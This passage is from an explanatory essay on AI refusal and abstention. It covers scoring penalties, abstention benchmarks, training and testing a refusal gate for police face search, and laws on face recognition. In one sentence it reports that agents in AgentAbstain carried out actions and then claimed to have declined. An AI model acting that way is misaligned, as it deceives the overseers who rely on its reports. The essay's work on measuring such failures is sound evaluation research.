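With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. A penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90%, and a penalty of 99 raises it to 99%, the same threshold as the cost rule with costs of 1 and 99.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a factual question twice and withheld its answer if the two responses disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero.

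Stating the penalty was not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even with error rates above 10%.

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training. They trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. On difficult maths problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the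 model declined about a third of the problems.

A very high penalty can ruin the training by teaching the model to decline everything, as happened to the puzzle model at a penalty of 20. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens even with a penalty of 1. The training method compares several answers to the same question, so the model has nothing to learn from once it declines every time. A developer who thinks a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as a false refusal may therefore be unable to train with a penalty of 99. Training with a smaller penalty and setting the threshold afterwards may work better. *TIAR* (2026) instead varies the reward for declining with the difficulty of the question, from 0 when half of the model's attempts are right to 1 when none are.

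These experiments mostly used valid questions that the model might get wrong. For invalid inputs, grading also has to account for the input being invalid. If the grader only compares the reply with the patient's true diagnosis, a model that writes "normal" about a blank X-ray will usually earn a point. The grader should count any diagnosis from a blank image as wrong, even if it happens to be true.

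Rewarding only the final decision may also be too crude. *HumblePRM* (2026) trained a vision-language model to decline when an image was ambiguous. With rewards for the final decision, the model declined because of ambiguity in 48.3% of cases, almost unchanged from 48.7% before training. Rewards for individual reasoning steps raised the rate to 61.6%, probably because the final reward is the same whether the model misread the image or noticed the ambiguity and answered anyway.

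### Training a face matcher to refuse

A face matcher produces embeddings and has no words in which to refuse, so a vendor would probably do best to train a separate gate and leave the matcher alone. TIDE's results suggest building the training set from matched versions of the same case. The vendor could film volunteers with surveillance cameras and make several probe images of each person:

| Probe image | Correct response |
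|---|---|
| A frame from the video | Search |
| The same frame, brightened | Search |
| An artist's sketch of the volunteer | Refuse |
| The frame with another person's eyes or mouth pasted in | Refuse |
| The frame merged with another volunteer's face | Refuse |

The brightened frame keeps the gate from learning to reject every edit. The vendor should save all the versions at the same size and in the same format. Otherwise the gate might learn to recognize scanned files instead of sketches, and accept a sketch that an officer photographed with a phone. The valid frames should include dark, blurred and black-and-white ones, and show people of different skin tones, ages and sexes, so that the gate doesn't refuse some groups' photographs more often than others'.

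Three of the five versions used in training are invalid, but in use perhaps one probe in 50 would be. The odds of an invalid input are therefore 3:2 in training and 1:49 in use, so the vendor should divide the gate's odds by 73.5 before applying the cost rule. A 1% chance in use then corresponds to a raw score of about 43%. If the vendor forgot the correction and refused everything with a raw score above 1%, the gate would turn away images with as little as a 1 in 7,300 chance of being invalid.

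This training would not catch the photograph of Woody Harrelson, because nothing in the image itself is wrong. TIDE can reject some wrong images by comparing them with the accompanying question, but a face search doesn't include one. The vendor could require the officer to attach the original video frame and the case number, and have the software check that the probe came from that frame.

When the gate refuses, the software should return no candidates and no embedding that a later program could mistakenly use for a search. The message should state the problem and how to fix it: "The system did not search. This picture appears to be a drawing. Submit an original photograph or video frame of the person." *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) grades models' refusals partly on whether they identify the missing visual evidence, which is a sensible standard here too. In TIDE's tests, a single refusal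 sentence for all invalid images worked about as well as two, so the vendor can probably choose whatever wording helps the officer most. The vendor should avoid messages such as "eyes closed", which could prompt someone to paste in open eyes. The software should also keep a record of refused images, so that a supervisor can see if an officer submits edited versions until one passes.

Finally, the vendor should keep some kinds of invalid input out of training. It might train on sketches, pasted features and merged faces, and hold back sculpted heads, faces predicted from DNA, and sketches that AI has turned into realistic pictures. The AI-redrawn sketches would be especially informative because they look like photographs. The vendor should also reserve some volunteers, artists and editing programs for testing, so that the gate can't pass by recognising a familiar face or drawing style. If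 the gate fails on a held-back kind, the vendor will want to train on it, and will then need a new kind for testing.

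## How should refusal be tested?

A vendor that has set aside some kinds of invalid input for testing still has to decide what to measure. The usual metrics capture different things, and a gate can score well on one of them but frustrate or mislead users.

### What each measure tells an operator

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input higher than a random normal one. It does not measure how many inputs the system will refuse, so testers often set the threshold to catch a fixed share of OOD inputs, such as 95%, and report how many normal ones the detector refuses. For example, a classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.88 but still flagged 38.5% of normal images when set to catch 95% of OOD ones.

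Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images and report the share of OOD images that are also accepted. Both figures are called "FPR95", so an operator comparing two products should check which one each vendor means.

Neither figure depends on how common invalid inputs are, but the share of refusals that are correct does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are invalid. If the detector catches 95% of the invalid inputs and wrongly refuses 5% of the valid ones, it makes 95 correct refusals and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its refusals are correct. The table applies the same detector to 10,000 inputs with different shares of invalid ones.

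| Invalid inputs | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

In general, if a share π of the inputs is invalid, and the detector refuses a share t of the invalid inputs and a share f of the valid ones, the share of refusals that are right is

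πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With 1% of inputs invalid and the same catch rate, f must be below about 1% for at least half of the refusals to be right. A detector with a higher f can still be useful. A hospital that can check a refused scan in a few seconds may accept 495 unnecessary checks to prevent 95 mistakes. But staff who learn that five in six refusals are wrong will be tempted to override the correct ones too.

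Misses are also hard to find because they are rare. In the example, the detector accepts 9,410 inputs, and only five of them are invalid. An auditor who examined 1,000 accepted inputs at random would find, on average, about 0.5 invalid inputs. To measure misses, an operator therefore has to submit inputs already known to be invalid.

A risk–coverage curve shows how reliable a system's answers are when it refuses different shares of its inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, and the fourth, eighth, ninth and tenth are wrong. If the system gives only the top three, coverage is 30% and risk is zero. At 70% coverage, one answer in seven is wrong, and at full coverage, four in ten are. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, but an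 operator needs the full curve to see how many inputs the system can answer at a tolerable risk.

Risk is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write "I don't know" when it was unsure. At the most cautious setting, the model gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training, and it solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer. If the ordinary model answered every problem, the cautious one answered about 27% of them and got a third of those wrong. The training helped a great deal, but a user who took 8.9% as the chance that an answer is wrong would trust the model far too much.

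### MedObvious

MedObvious, which Khan and colleagues released in March 2026, has 1,880 tasks in five tiers. Each task shows a grid of four or nine medical images. In most tasks, one image doesn't belong, for example because it is upside down or shows another part of the body. In 705 tasks (37.5%), nothing is wrong, and the model should report that. The last column gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model overall.

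| Tier | Tasks | What it tests | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 440 | Wrong orientation or imaging method | 68.8% |
| Diversity | 480 | Finer differences, with images from more sources | 67.2% |
| Scaling | 360 | Nine images instead of four | 50.5% |
| Semantics | 320 | Wrong body part or view | 84.0% |
| Triage | 280 | Gross abnormalities and mixed imaging methods | 49.2% |

The fall when the number of images rises from four to nine suggests that models don't systematically compare them all. This matters for CT and MRI, where one study can contain hundreds of slices.

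Khan and colleagues tested 17 models without any extra training:

- Seven general open models: Pixtral-12B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, two versions of InternVL (2.5 and 3, both 8B) and three of Qwen (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B).
- Four medical models: LLaVA-Med-7B, Fleming-8B, MedGemma 1.5 4B and Lingshu-7B.
- Six proprietary models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano.

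The best average was 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for the human expert. These averages match the mean of seven figures (accuracy in each of five question formats, on grids with a fault, and on grids without one), so they are not exactly the share of tasks answered correctly.

Several models reported faults in most of the grids that had none. The table shows this for some of those models, and how the question format affected the results. Both formats ask where the fault is, but one gives the model a list of options and the other has it state the position itself.

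| Model | Average | Faultless grids | Fault's position, from options | Fault's position, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2% | 60.9% | 58.7% | 82.1% |
| Lingshu-7B | 56.6% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.4% | 26.3% | 67.2% | 45.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 49.7% | 64.1% | 23.6% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 49.6% | 14.8% | 43.4% | 41.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 39.0% | 5.3% | 31.0% | 22.5% |
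| Human expert | 88.4% | 95.7% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

GPT-4.1-nano was right on about 30% of the tasks, less than the 37.5% that a program would score by always reporting "no fault". MedGemma's results differed by more than 60 percentage points between the two formats, while the human expert's differed little. A hospital should therefore test a model with the exact prompt and answer format its software will use.

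The models in this test are mostly small, and all are now well behind the leading ones. Newer models pass the crudest checks. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026). They asked one yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it showed a polyp. When they replaced 183 images with plain grey ones, no model reported the finding, and every model asked for a better image.

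The models did much worse when the researchers erased the lesion and left the rest of the image in place, still reporting the finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of 219 such images. The correct answer for these images is "no" rather than a refusal, but the test does measure whether the answer depends on the evidence. Some erasures were imperfect, and two specialists, each reading images from their own field, still saw the lesion in 16 of 36. On the other 20, the models reported it 43.3% of the time on average, so leftover traces probably explain only part of the result.

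### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Text-only questions can also lack necessary information. Someone might ask how much medicine to give a dog without mentioning its weight, when the prescription is per kilogram. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, mixing answerable questions with ones that a model should decline, or at least answer with a caveat, for reasons such as missing context, false premises, outdated knowledge and answers that nobody knows. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

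They also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but it became no better, and sometimes worse, at declining the others. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. (Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.)

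Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall (the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines) because precision (the share of refusals that are right) was generally high. But precision depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They made up 44.7% of the AbstentionBench sample that Arora and colleagues used. A model with 90% precision on that sample would have only about 10% precision if 1% of its users' questions were unanswerable.

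Later studies mostly agree that ordinary reasoning training harms refusal. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models from six families declined less reliably than people did. The models kept reasoning after they had identified what was missing, which took at most about a quarter of their reasoning. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, report that when Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that a problem lacked a premise, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models recognise unsolvable problems internally but fail to decline them.

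The likely cause is that this training mostly uses solvable problems and rewards a correct final answer. Different training does help, as this explanation predicts. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out, to respond as it would if the prompt had told it to decline unanswerable questions. After ten training steps, it declined 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, including many about history and graduate-level science, up from 47.0%. The gain disappeared when they put the missing rate back into the problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had worked out whether information was missing, which improved refusal by 14.7% on average. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model that learned to refuse through reinforcement learning and also improved on two benchmarks not used in its training.

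Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Among larger models, the trend varies by model family. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents that can send emails, delete files and move money. Across model generations, Claude and Gemini improved by 13 and 22 percentage points, respectively, at declining tasks they should not carry out. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at declining.

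### Tests that flatter a system

A test that contains only invalid inputs gives a perfect score to a system that refuses everything. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none in the room. Adding a policy and examples to the prompt raised the refusal rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6%. But the test had no valid instructions, so it doesn't show whether the robot would also have refused to pick up a duck that was there.

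*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows that a raw refusal rate can be misleading. The study gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra declined about 74% of the questions without a correct option, but it also declined 63% of those with one. On average, removing the correct option raised the models' refusal rates by only five percentage points.

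Pairs solve this problem. Each of the 263 pairs in *AgentAbstain* has a task that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should decline, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both properly. An agent that always refuses scores zero, as does one that never refuses, and random choice can't exceed 25%. The best score was 59.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% but made different mistakes:

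| Model | Valid tasks carried out | Invalid tasks declined | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

An operator should ask for all three figures. The paired score keeps a system from scoring well by giving the same response every time, but it doesn't show which kind of error the system tends to make.

Tests can also be too easy when the invalid inputs look nothing like the valid ones. A vendor that tested current models only with grey images would report no errors and miss the failures on erased lesions. The choice of test images can also change which method appears best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the training images. On one common type of network, scores based on the gap between the top classes were strongest on the near group,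 while scores based on the arrangement of the embeddings became more competitive as the datasets became less similar to the training images.

Another mistake is to test a model on the same kinds of invalid input it was trained on. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions. For testing, they also made control images, in which the same software edited a different spot and left the lesion intact. A model's score was the share of erased images in which it denied the lesion, minus the share of control images in which it did so. A model that always answers "no" scores zero, as does one that only detects editing. MedScope scored 0.76, and the best commercial model scored 0.47.

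They then tested MedScope on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair containing one frame with a polyp and one without. Its score fell to 0.24, no better than before its training. A second version, whose training also included unedited images, scored 0.61 on unedited frames from a hospital not included in its training data. The original test had made the first version look ready for unedited images when it was not.

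Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by changing the model each time it scores badly. Gurram and colleagues had done this with their main test, so they added test sets that they had not used during development.

Finally, a method can appear better only because it refuses more. In Li and Gu's experiment, a model trained on one problem declined 86.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 76.7% for a model trained on 1,120. But it also refused more answerable questions, 3.2% compared with 0.9%. If 100 of 10,000 questions were unanswerable, the model trained on one problem would make about 86 correct refusals and 317 false ones, and the model trained on 1,120 would make about 77 and 89. It isn't obvious which is better. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same false refusal rate, or plot their results across a range of thresholds. It would also need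 more data, because the test had only about 340 answerable questions, so the two rates amount to roughly 11 and three false refusals.

### Unusual inputs or wrong answers?

Guérin and colleagues advise judging a monitor by the wrong answers it catches rather than by how well it detects OOD inputs. The choice of measure affects which method performs best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the model's probabilities were best at catching mistakes on normal images, while other kinds of score often did better on OOD images.

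Researchers who study language models face a similar choice. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes whether a question has an answer from whether a particular model will get it right. AbstentionBench labels questions only by whether they have an answer. As Arora and colleagues point out, a model therefore gets no credit for declining a solvable but very hard mathematics problem, even if it would have answered wrongly. Some of ChatGPT Astra's refusals of questions that had a correct option may also have been sensible, because it might have chosen a wrong one.

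Counting wrong answers works for valid inputs, but it can favor the wrong detector when inputs are invalid. Suppose a hospital sends a model 1,000 scans, 50 of which are of the wrong patient. The model answers "normal" for all 50, which happens to be true of 40 of the intended patients. It also misreads 30 of the other 950 scans. Detector A refuses the 50 scans of the wrong patients, and detector B refuses the 30 that the model would misread. B prevents 30 wrong answers and A prevents only 10, even though none of the 50 answers A stopped were based on a scan of the intended patient.

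As in training, the solution is to count any answer to an invalid input as a failure. A then prevents 50 failures and B prevents 30. A test should report three numbers separately: invalid inputs answered, valid inputs answered wrongly, and valid inputs refused that the model would have answered correctly. To get the last number, the tester has to run the model on the refused inputs too.

### A test for a deployed face search

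Testing a police face search properly would take volunteers, real surveillance cameras and the examiners who normally run the searches. The gallery should be as large as the one police use and include photographs of only about half of the volunteers, so that the right result is sometimes to name nobody.

The invalid probes should include the kinds that the vendor kept out of training, such as AI-redrawn sketches, and the tester should report results for each kind separately. A gate that stopped 900 pencil sketches and none of 100 AI-redrawn ones would catch 90% of the invalid probes overall, but officers could still search with any AI-redrawn sketch. The tester should also submit sharp photographs of lookalikes to check whether the software compares the probe with the case record.

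The tester should pair each invalid probe with a valid one of the same volunteer, and give the gate credit for a pair only if it refuses the invalid probe and accepts the valid one. When the gate refuses a valid probe, such as a dark or blurred frame, the tester should run the search anyway. If the right person appears among the candidates, the refusal deprived the police of a lead. The tester should also check the search log after every refusal, because a message on the screen does not prove that no search took place. In *AgentAbstain*, agents carried out the action and then claimed to have declined in 115 runs, 2.6% of those in which they should have declined.

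To check whether false refusals fall more heavily on some demographic groups, the tester should compare groups at the one threshold that police will use, because separate thresholds could hide the difference. The tester needs roughly 1,050 valid probes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false refusal rates of 5% and 8%. Each probe should come from a different person, because frames from the same video are not independent tests.

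A test that submits each picture only once would miss the New York detectives' practice of editing a picture and searching again. If each edited version had an independent 5% chance of passing the gate, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions passed. Real attempts aren't independent, and an examiner may learn from the refusal message how to get past the gate. The tester should therefore give examiners a refused picture, their usual editing software and ten tries, and count how often at least one version passes. Repeating this with a wrongly refused photograph would measure how easily an honest user can get a valid search through.

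The last part of the test should measure whom the examiners name. The tester could randomly assign examiners to work with or without the gate on the same set of cases, and record how often they choose the right person, choose the wrong one or correctly choose nobody. The cases should include some invalid probes that the gate misses. Examiners may trust a candidate list more because the picture has passed a check, and if so, they will name more innocent people from those probes than examiners who work without the gate. The gate is worth using only if it prevents more wrong identifications than it adds, and doesn't prevent too many correct ones.

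## Should the system refuse, and who should decide?

Even a gate that does well in such a test will turn away some usable pictures, so a vendor needs a good reason to build one. The argument for refusing an input rests on four claims:

- The output carries little information about the question.
- The operator cannot see this.
- A wrong answer harms a third party.
- The system can detect the input cheaply enough.

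All four conditions hold for a face search on a pencil sketch. When an input meets only some of them, a warning or a request for a better picture may work better than a refusal.

### Testing the argument

The sketch tests described earlier show that each person on a candidate list can be very unlikely to be the one sought. When the Michigan State researchers searched with forensic sketches, each of the 200 people listed had, on average, a 0.02% chance of being the right person, compared with 0.01% for anyone in the gallery. In NIST's easier test, each of the best system's 50 candidates had an average chance of about 0.5%. People near the top of a list presumably had better odds. But the galleries in these tests always contained the right person, and a police gallery may not. A grainy surveillance still differs from a sketch because it contains some information about the culprit's face.

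An officer who submits a sketch knows that it is a sketch but can't tell from the candidate list how little the result means. The people who later rely on the result may know even less, and a judge who isn't told that the probe image was poor can't allow for it. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a search on grainy photographs linked Robert Dillon to a crime more than 300 miles from his home. The complaint alleges that the warrant application did not mention the low quality of the probe image or the licence plate records indicating that his vehicles were not in the county around the time of the crime. In a Cleveland murder case, according to ACLU of Ohio, police applied for a search warrant without telling the judge that they were relying on face recognition.

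In police work, the harm can fall on third parties who did not choose the risk. Officers arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife and accused him of trying to lure a child. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her near Detroit, partly because of face recognition, and she spent 10 hours in jail, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). A patient who asks a chatbot about a mole mostly risks their own health, and might accept a doubtful answer if they knew it was doubtful. That is a reason to tell the patient that the photograph is missing, but not to end the conversation.

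Software can easily detect missing files and most drawings, but it can't tell from the picture alone that a sharp photograph shows the wrong person. If the software doesn't check where the picture came from, the rule has to apply to the officer instead.

### Is a weak lead better than none?

Police follow up anonymous tips, many of which are wrong, so arguably they should also be allowed a few names from a sketch. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, the judge in the Cleveland case likened the match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself to establish probable cause.

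An informant may have seen or heard something that detectives can check, but a face recognition match is only a resemblance, and a line-up tests that same resemblance again. For this reason, the ACLU of Maryland argues that police should not be allowed to arrest anyone on a match and a line-up alone. Phone records, DNA or proof of where the person was would be a better test.

Weak leads also expose many innocent people to investigation. If police had checked all 50 candidates from the best system in NIST's sketch test, they would have found the right person in about one search in four, and investigated at least 49 innocent people each time. This is hard to justify for a beer theft, but it might be worth doing in a murder case with no other leads, provided that nobody was arrested on the match alone.

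Relying too heavily on a weak lead can also damage the case against a guilty person. In Cleveland, police found evidence in the home of the suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, and charged him with murder. The trial judge threw out the evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. If Tolbert was the killer, police endangered the prosecution by treating the match as more than a lead.

### Inputs that a model might handle anyway

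Models can do well on inputs they were not trained on. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of photographs, for example, the classifier they tested still labelled most of them correctly.

This is a good objection to refusing all unusual inputs, but a weaker one to refusing invalid inputs, because even a better model can't recover information that isn't in the sketch.

Some researchers have built software specifically to match sketches with photographs, so for that software a sketch is an intended input and need not be out of distribution. The sketch can still be invalid, because developers can train the software to allow for an artist's style but not for a witness's mistakes. In 2019, the Georgetown University researchers who obtained the New York records recommended that police stop submitting sketches to systems "not expressly designed for this purpose", which leaves room for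 a specialised tool.

A vendor who wants that exception should have to test its tool on sketches drawn from witnesses' descriptions, not from photographs. If the tool passed, police could use it as a separate product with its own published error rates, so a sketch would no longer return the same kind of list as a photograph.

### Who gets refused

Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021) tested models that decline to answer when they are unsure, using five image and text datasets. Declining raised average accuracy, but it could widen the accuracy gaps between groups, and it lowered accuracy for some groups.

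This can happen when a model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Suppose it answers correctly for 40 of 100 people in a group. A confidence threshold might remove 20 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones, reducing accuracy on the remaining answers from 40% to 29%. The paper found that declining helped every group when the researchers first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. A developer should therefore check each group's accuracy before adding a threshold as well as after.

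The harm from a false refusal depends on what the operator does next. A language check in an interview product might refuse to score applicants with strong accents, who could then be turned down if the employer treats a missing score as a bad one. In a police face search, a false refusal deprives the victim of a possible lead but makes innocent people who resemble the culprit safer. If the software refused more photographs of dark-skinned people, some crimes would be harder to solve, but fewer dark-skinned people would face a false match.

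Removing the gate would leave in place the higher error rates that Cuellar and colleagues found for women and for Black people, so it would not make the outcome fair. A better response is to measure false refusals for each group and offer another route to anyone the system refuses.

### Editing after a refusal

A refusal could make things worse if the officer edits the picture until the software accepts it, as New York detectives did when searches returned nothing. The edited picture might be less reliable than the one the software refused, and it would look more trustworthy because it had passed a check.

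Logging is the most common safeguard. Colorado requires agencies to keep records "sufficient to facilitate public reporting and auditing", according to Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-18-306* (2026). A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet has police keep records of all face recognition examinations. But a log discourages editing only if it includes the pictures and someone looks at them.

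Police in Maryland can meet detailed reporting requirements without revealing that they edited an image. Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 808 (Senate Bill 182)* (2024) requires them to publish how many searches they ran and how many matches led to further action, but searches of ten edited versions of one face would only add ten to the search count. Prosecutors must also give the defence the names of the system and databases and any results that police followed up. They don't have to disclose the probe image or the failed searches under these rules, so a defendant might never learn from the required disclosures that a detective had pasted in new eyes. The Georgetown researchers recommended disclosing the original picture, every edit, the full candidate list and the defendant's rank on it.

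Keeping the original photograph makes human review more useful. The Georgetown researchers advised examiners to compare a candidate only with the original, without even colour correction. California already has a similar rule for text: since January 2026, police who use AI to write reports have had to keep the first AI draft and the source recordings, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. A law could require the same for photographs. An original as poor as the New York drugstore still will not help much, but a reviewer who sees it can at least decide that it is too poor to support any match.

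A limit on retries reduces the chance that a bad edit gets through. In the earlier example of an examiner with ten tries, the chance that at least one version passes would fall from 40% to 14% if only three were allowed. The limit should apply to the case, because an officer who reached a personal limit could ask a colleague to continue. It should also apply only to edits. An officer who goes back to the video for a sharper frame is following the refusal message, and should be able to try as many frames as the video contains.

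A bill before Congress, the *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would go further by requiring a court order for most searches. The order would list the photographs that police may use, forbid searches with any others, and expire within seven days. An edited picture would presumably count as a different photograph, so the officer would have to explain it to a judge.

These safeguards should make editing much less of a problem among officers who act in good faith, because they would know that a reviewer will see the original and that the defence can ask about the edits. The safeguards do little if an officer can take the refused picture to another product that has no gate, which is one reason not to leave the decision to individual vendors.

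### Forms of refusal

A system that detects an invalid input can return no answer (a hard refusal), give its usual answer with a warning, or refer the case to a person or another tool. It can also give a labelled low-validity answer, which carries a more specific warning, such as "In tests, searches on sketches like this one listed the right person about one time in 20."

Warnings are easy to add, but users can easily ignore them. Clearview AI includes a disclaimer about reliability with its search results, according to the ACLU of Ohio, but Cleveland police still used a result to get a warrant. A specific label should work better because it appears only when something is wrong. But the officer still sees the faces, and a wrong suggestion can mislead people, as it did in Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment. Referring the case to a person or another tool avoids this problem if the system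 withholds its guess, but it helps only if that person or tool has better evidence than the input the system refused.

| System | Input | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | A sketch, a pasted face or a photograph of someone else | Hard refusal and a request for the original frame |
| Face search | A poor but genuine photograph of the suspect | Labelled answer, shown only to a trained examiner |
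| Job interview | Speech in the wrong language, or speech the software can't decipher | No score, and referral to a human interviewer |
| Health chatbot | A missing or blank photograph | No diagnosis, a request to upload it again, and general advice |
| Health chatbot | A blurred photograph | A request for a new one, then referral to a doctor |

Face search systems should refuse outright any input they were not built for, because the person at risk isn't there to object. They should be more lenient with a poor photograph of the right person, since the threshold that removes false matches also hides many correct ones. The examiner should be free to return no candidates, and any warrant application that uses the result should include its label.

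If job interview software cannot assess an applicant, it should leave the score blank. If it entered a zero, an employer who sorted applicants by score would put that applicant last without reading why. The applicant should also learn that the software could not assess them, since they are the most likely to notice a mistake.

A health chatbot has the easiest task because the user can usually fix the problem. It can tell the user that no photo arrived and still explain which changes in a mole should prompt a visit to a doctor. A bare refusal could be harmful if the user took it to mean nothing was wrong. If the user describes something urgent, such as chest pain, the chatbot should direct them to emergency care whether or not the photo arrives.

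### What state laws cover

In *The Face of Criminality*, a law review article, Jones (2026) counts thirteen US states that regulate police use of face recognition. Their laws mostly forbid police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause, limit searches to serious crimes, or require human review. These rules govern when police may search and what they may do with the result, but few concern the picture police submit.

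Washington State's law, passed in 2020, is an exception. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.080 Use for surveillance, real-time identification, or persistent tracking* forbids police to identify anyone "based on a sketch or other manually produced image". It also forbids them to "substantively manipulate" an image in a way that is inconsistent with the provider's "intended use and training". (Washington County, where deputies searched with a sketch, is in Oregon. Jones describes Oregon's restriction as limited to body cameras.)

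At least two other states have adopted part of this. Colorado copied the clause on manipulation but has none on sketches (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 24-18-307*). Of the two clauses, Maryland's law, which took effect on October 1, 2024, includes only the one on sketches.

| Rule | Washington | Colorado | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No searches on sketches | Yes | No | Yes |
| No manipulation outside the provider's intended use | Yes | Yes | No |
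| A match can't be the only basis for probable cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wording matters for the cases described earlier. The next table gives a plain reading of the two laws that mention sketches, though a court might read them differently.

| Probe image | Washington | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil sketch | Barred | Barred |
| Realistic picture that AI made from a sketch | Probably barred, as it is "based on a sketch" | Unclear |
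| Suspect's photograph with another man's lips | Barred, unless the provider intends such edits | Unclear |
| Photograph of an actor who looks like the suspect | Apparently allowed | Arguably barred |
| Face predicted from DNA | Unclear | Unclear |

It is unclear whether Washington's law would forbid the Woody Harrelson search, because the photograph was neither drawn nor manipulated. Maryland's law forbids police to analyse an image of a person "who is not intended to be identified". Legislators may have been thinking of bystanders, but the words also fit Harrelson, since detectives were not trying to identify him. Maryland's law would probably have prevented the New York search anyway, because it allows face recognition only for listed crimes, most of them serious, and petty theft is not listed.

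Washington and Colorado's clause on manipulation lets the vendor determine much of what is legal. This helps the rule keep up with the technology. If a vendor trains its software on turned faces, police can use a 3D model to turn a face without waiting for a new law. But a vendor that sells a tool for creating "proxy images" could argue that heavy editing is what it intends. The clause would be stronger if the vendor also had to publish tests of each kind of edit it allows.

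Maryland has the clearest penalty of the three. Prosecutors generally can't use a result from a forbidden search, or other evidence derived from it, unless a legal exception applies. Anyone can also sue to make a police agency comply. Excluding evidence gives police a reason to follow the rule when they expect a trial, but it does less to help someone like Woodruff, who had already been jailed when prosecutors dropped the charges.

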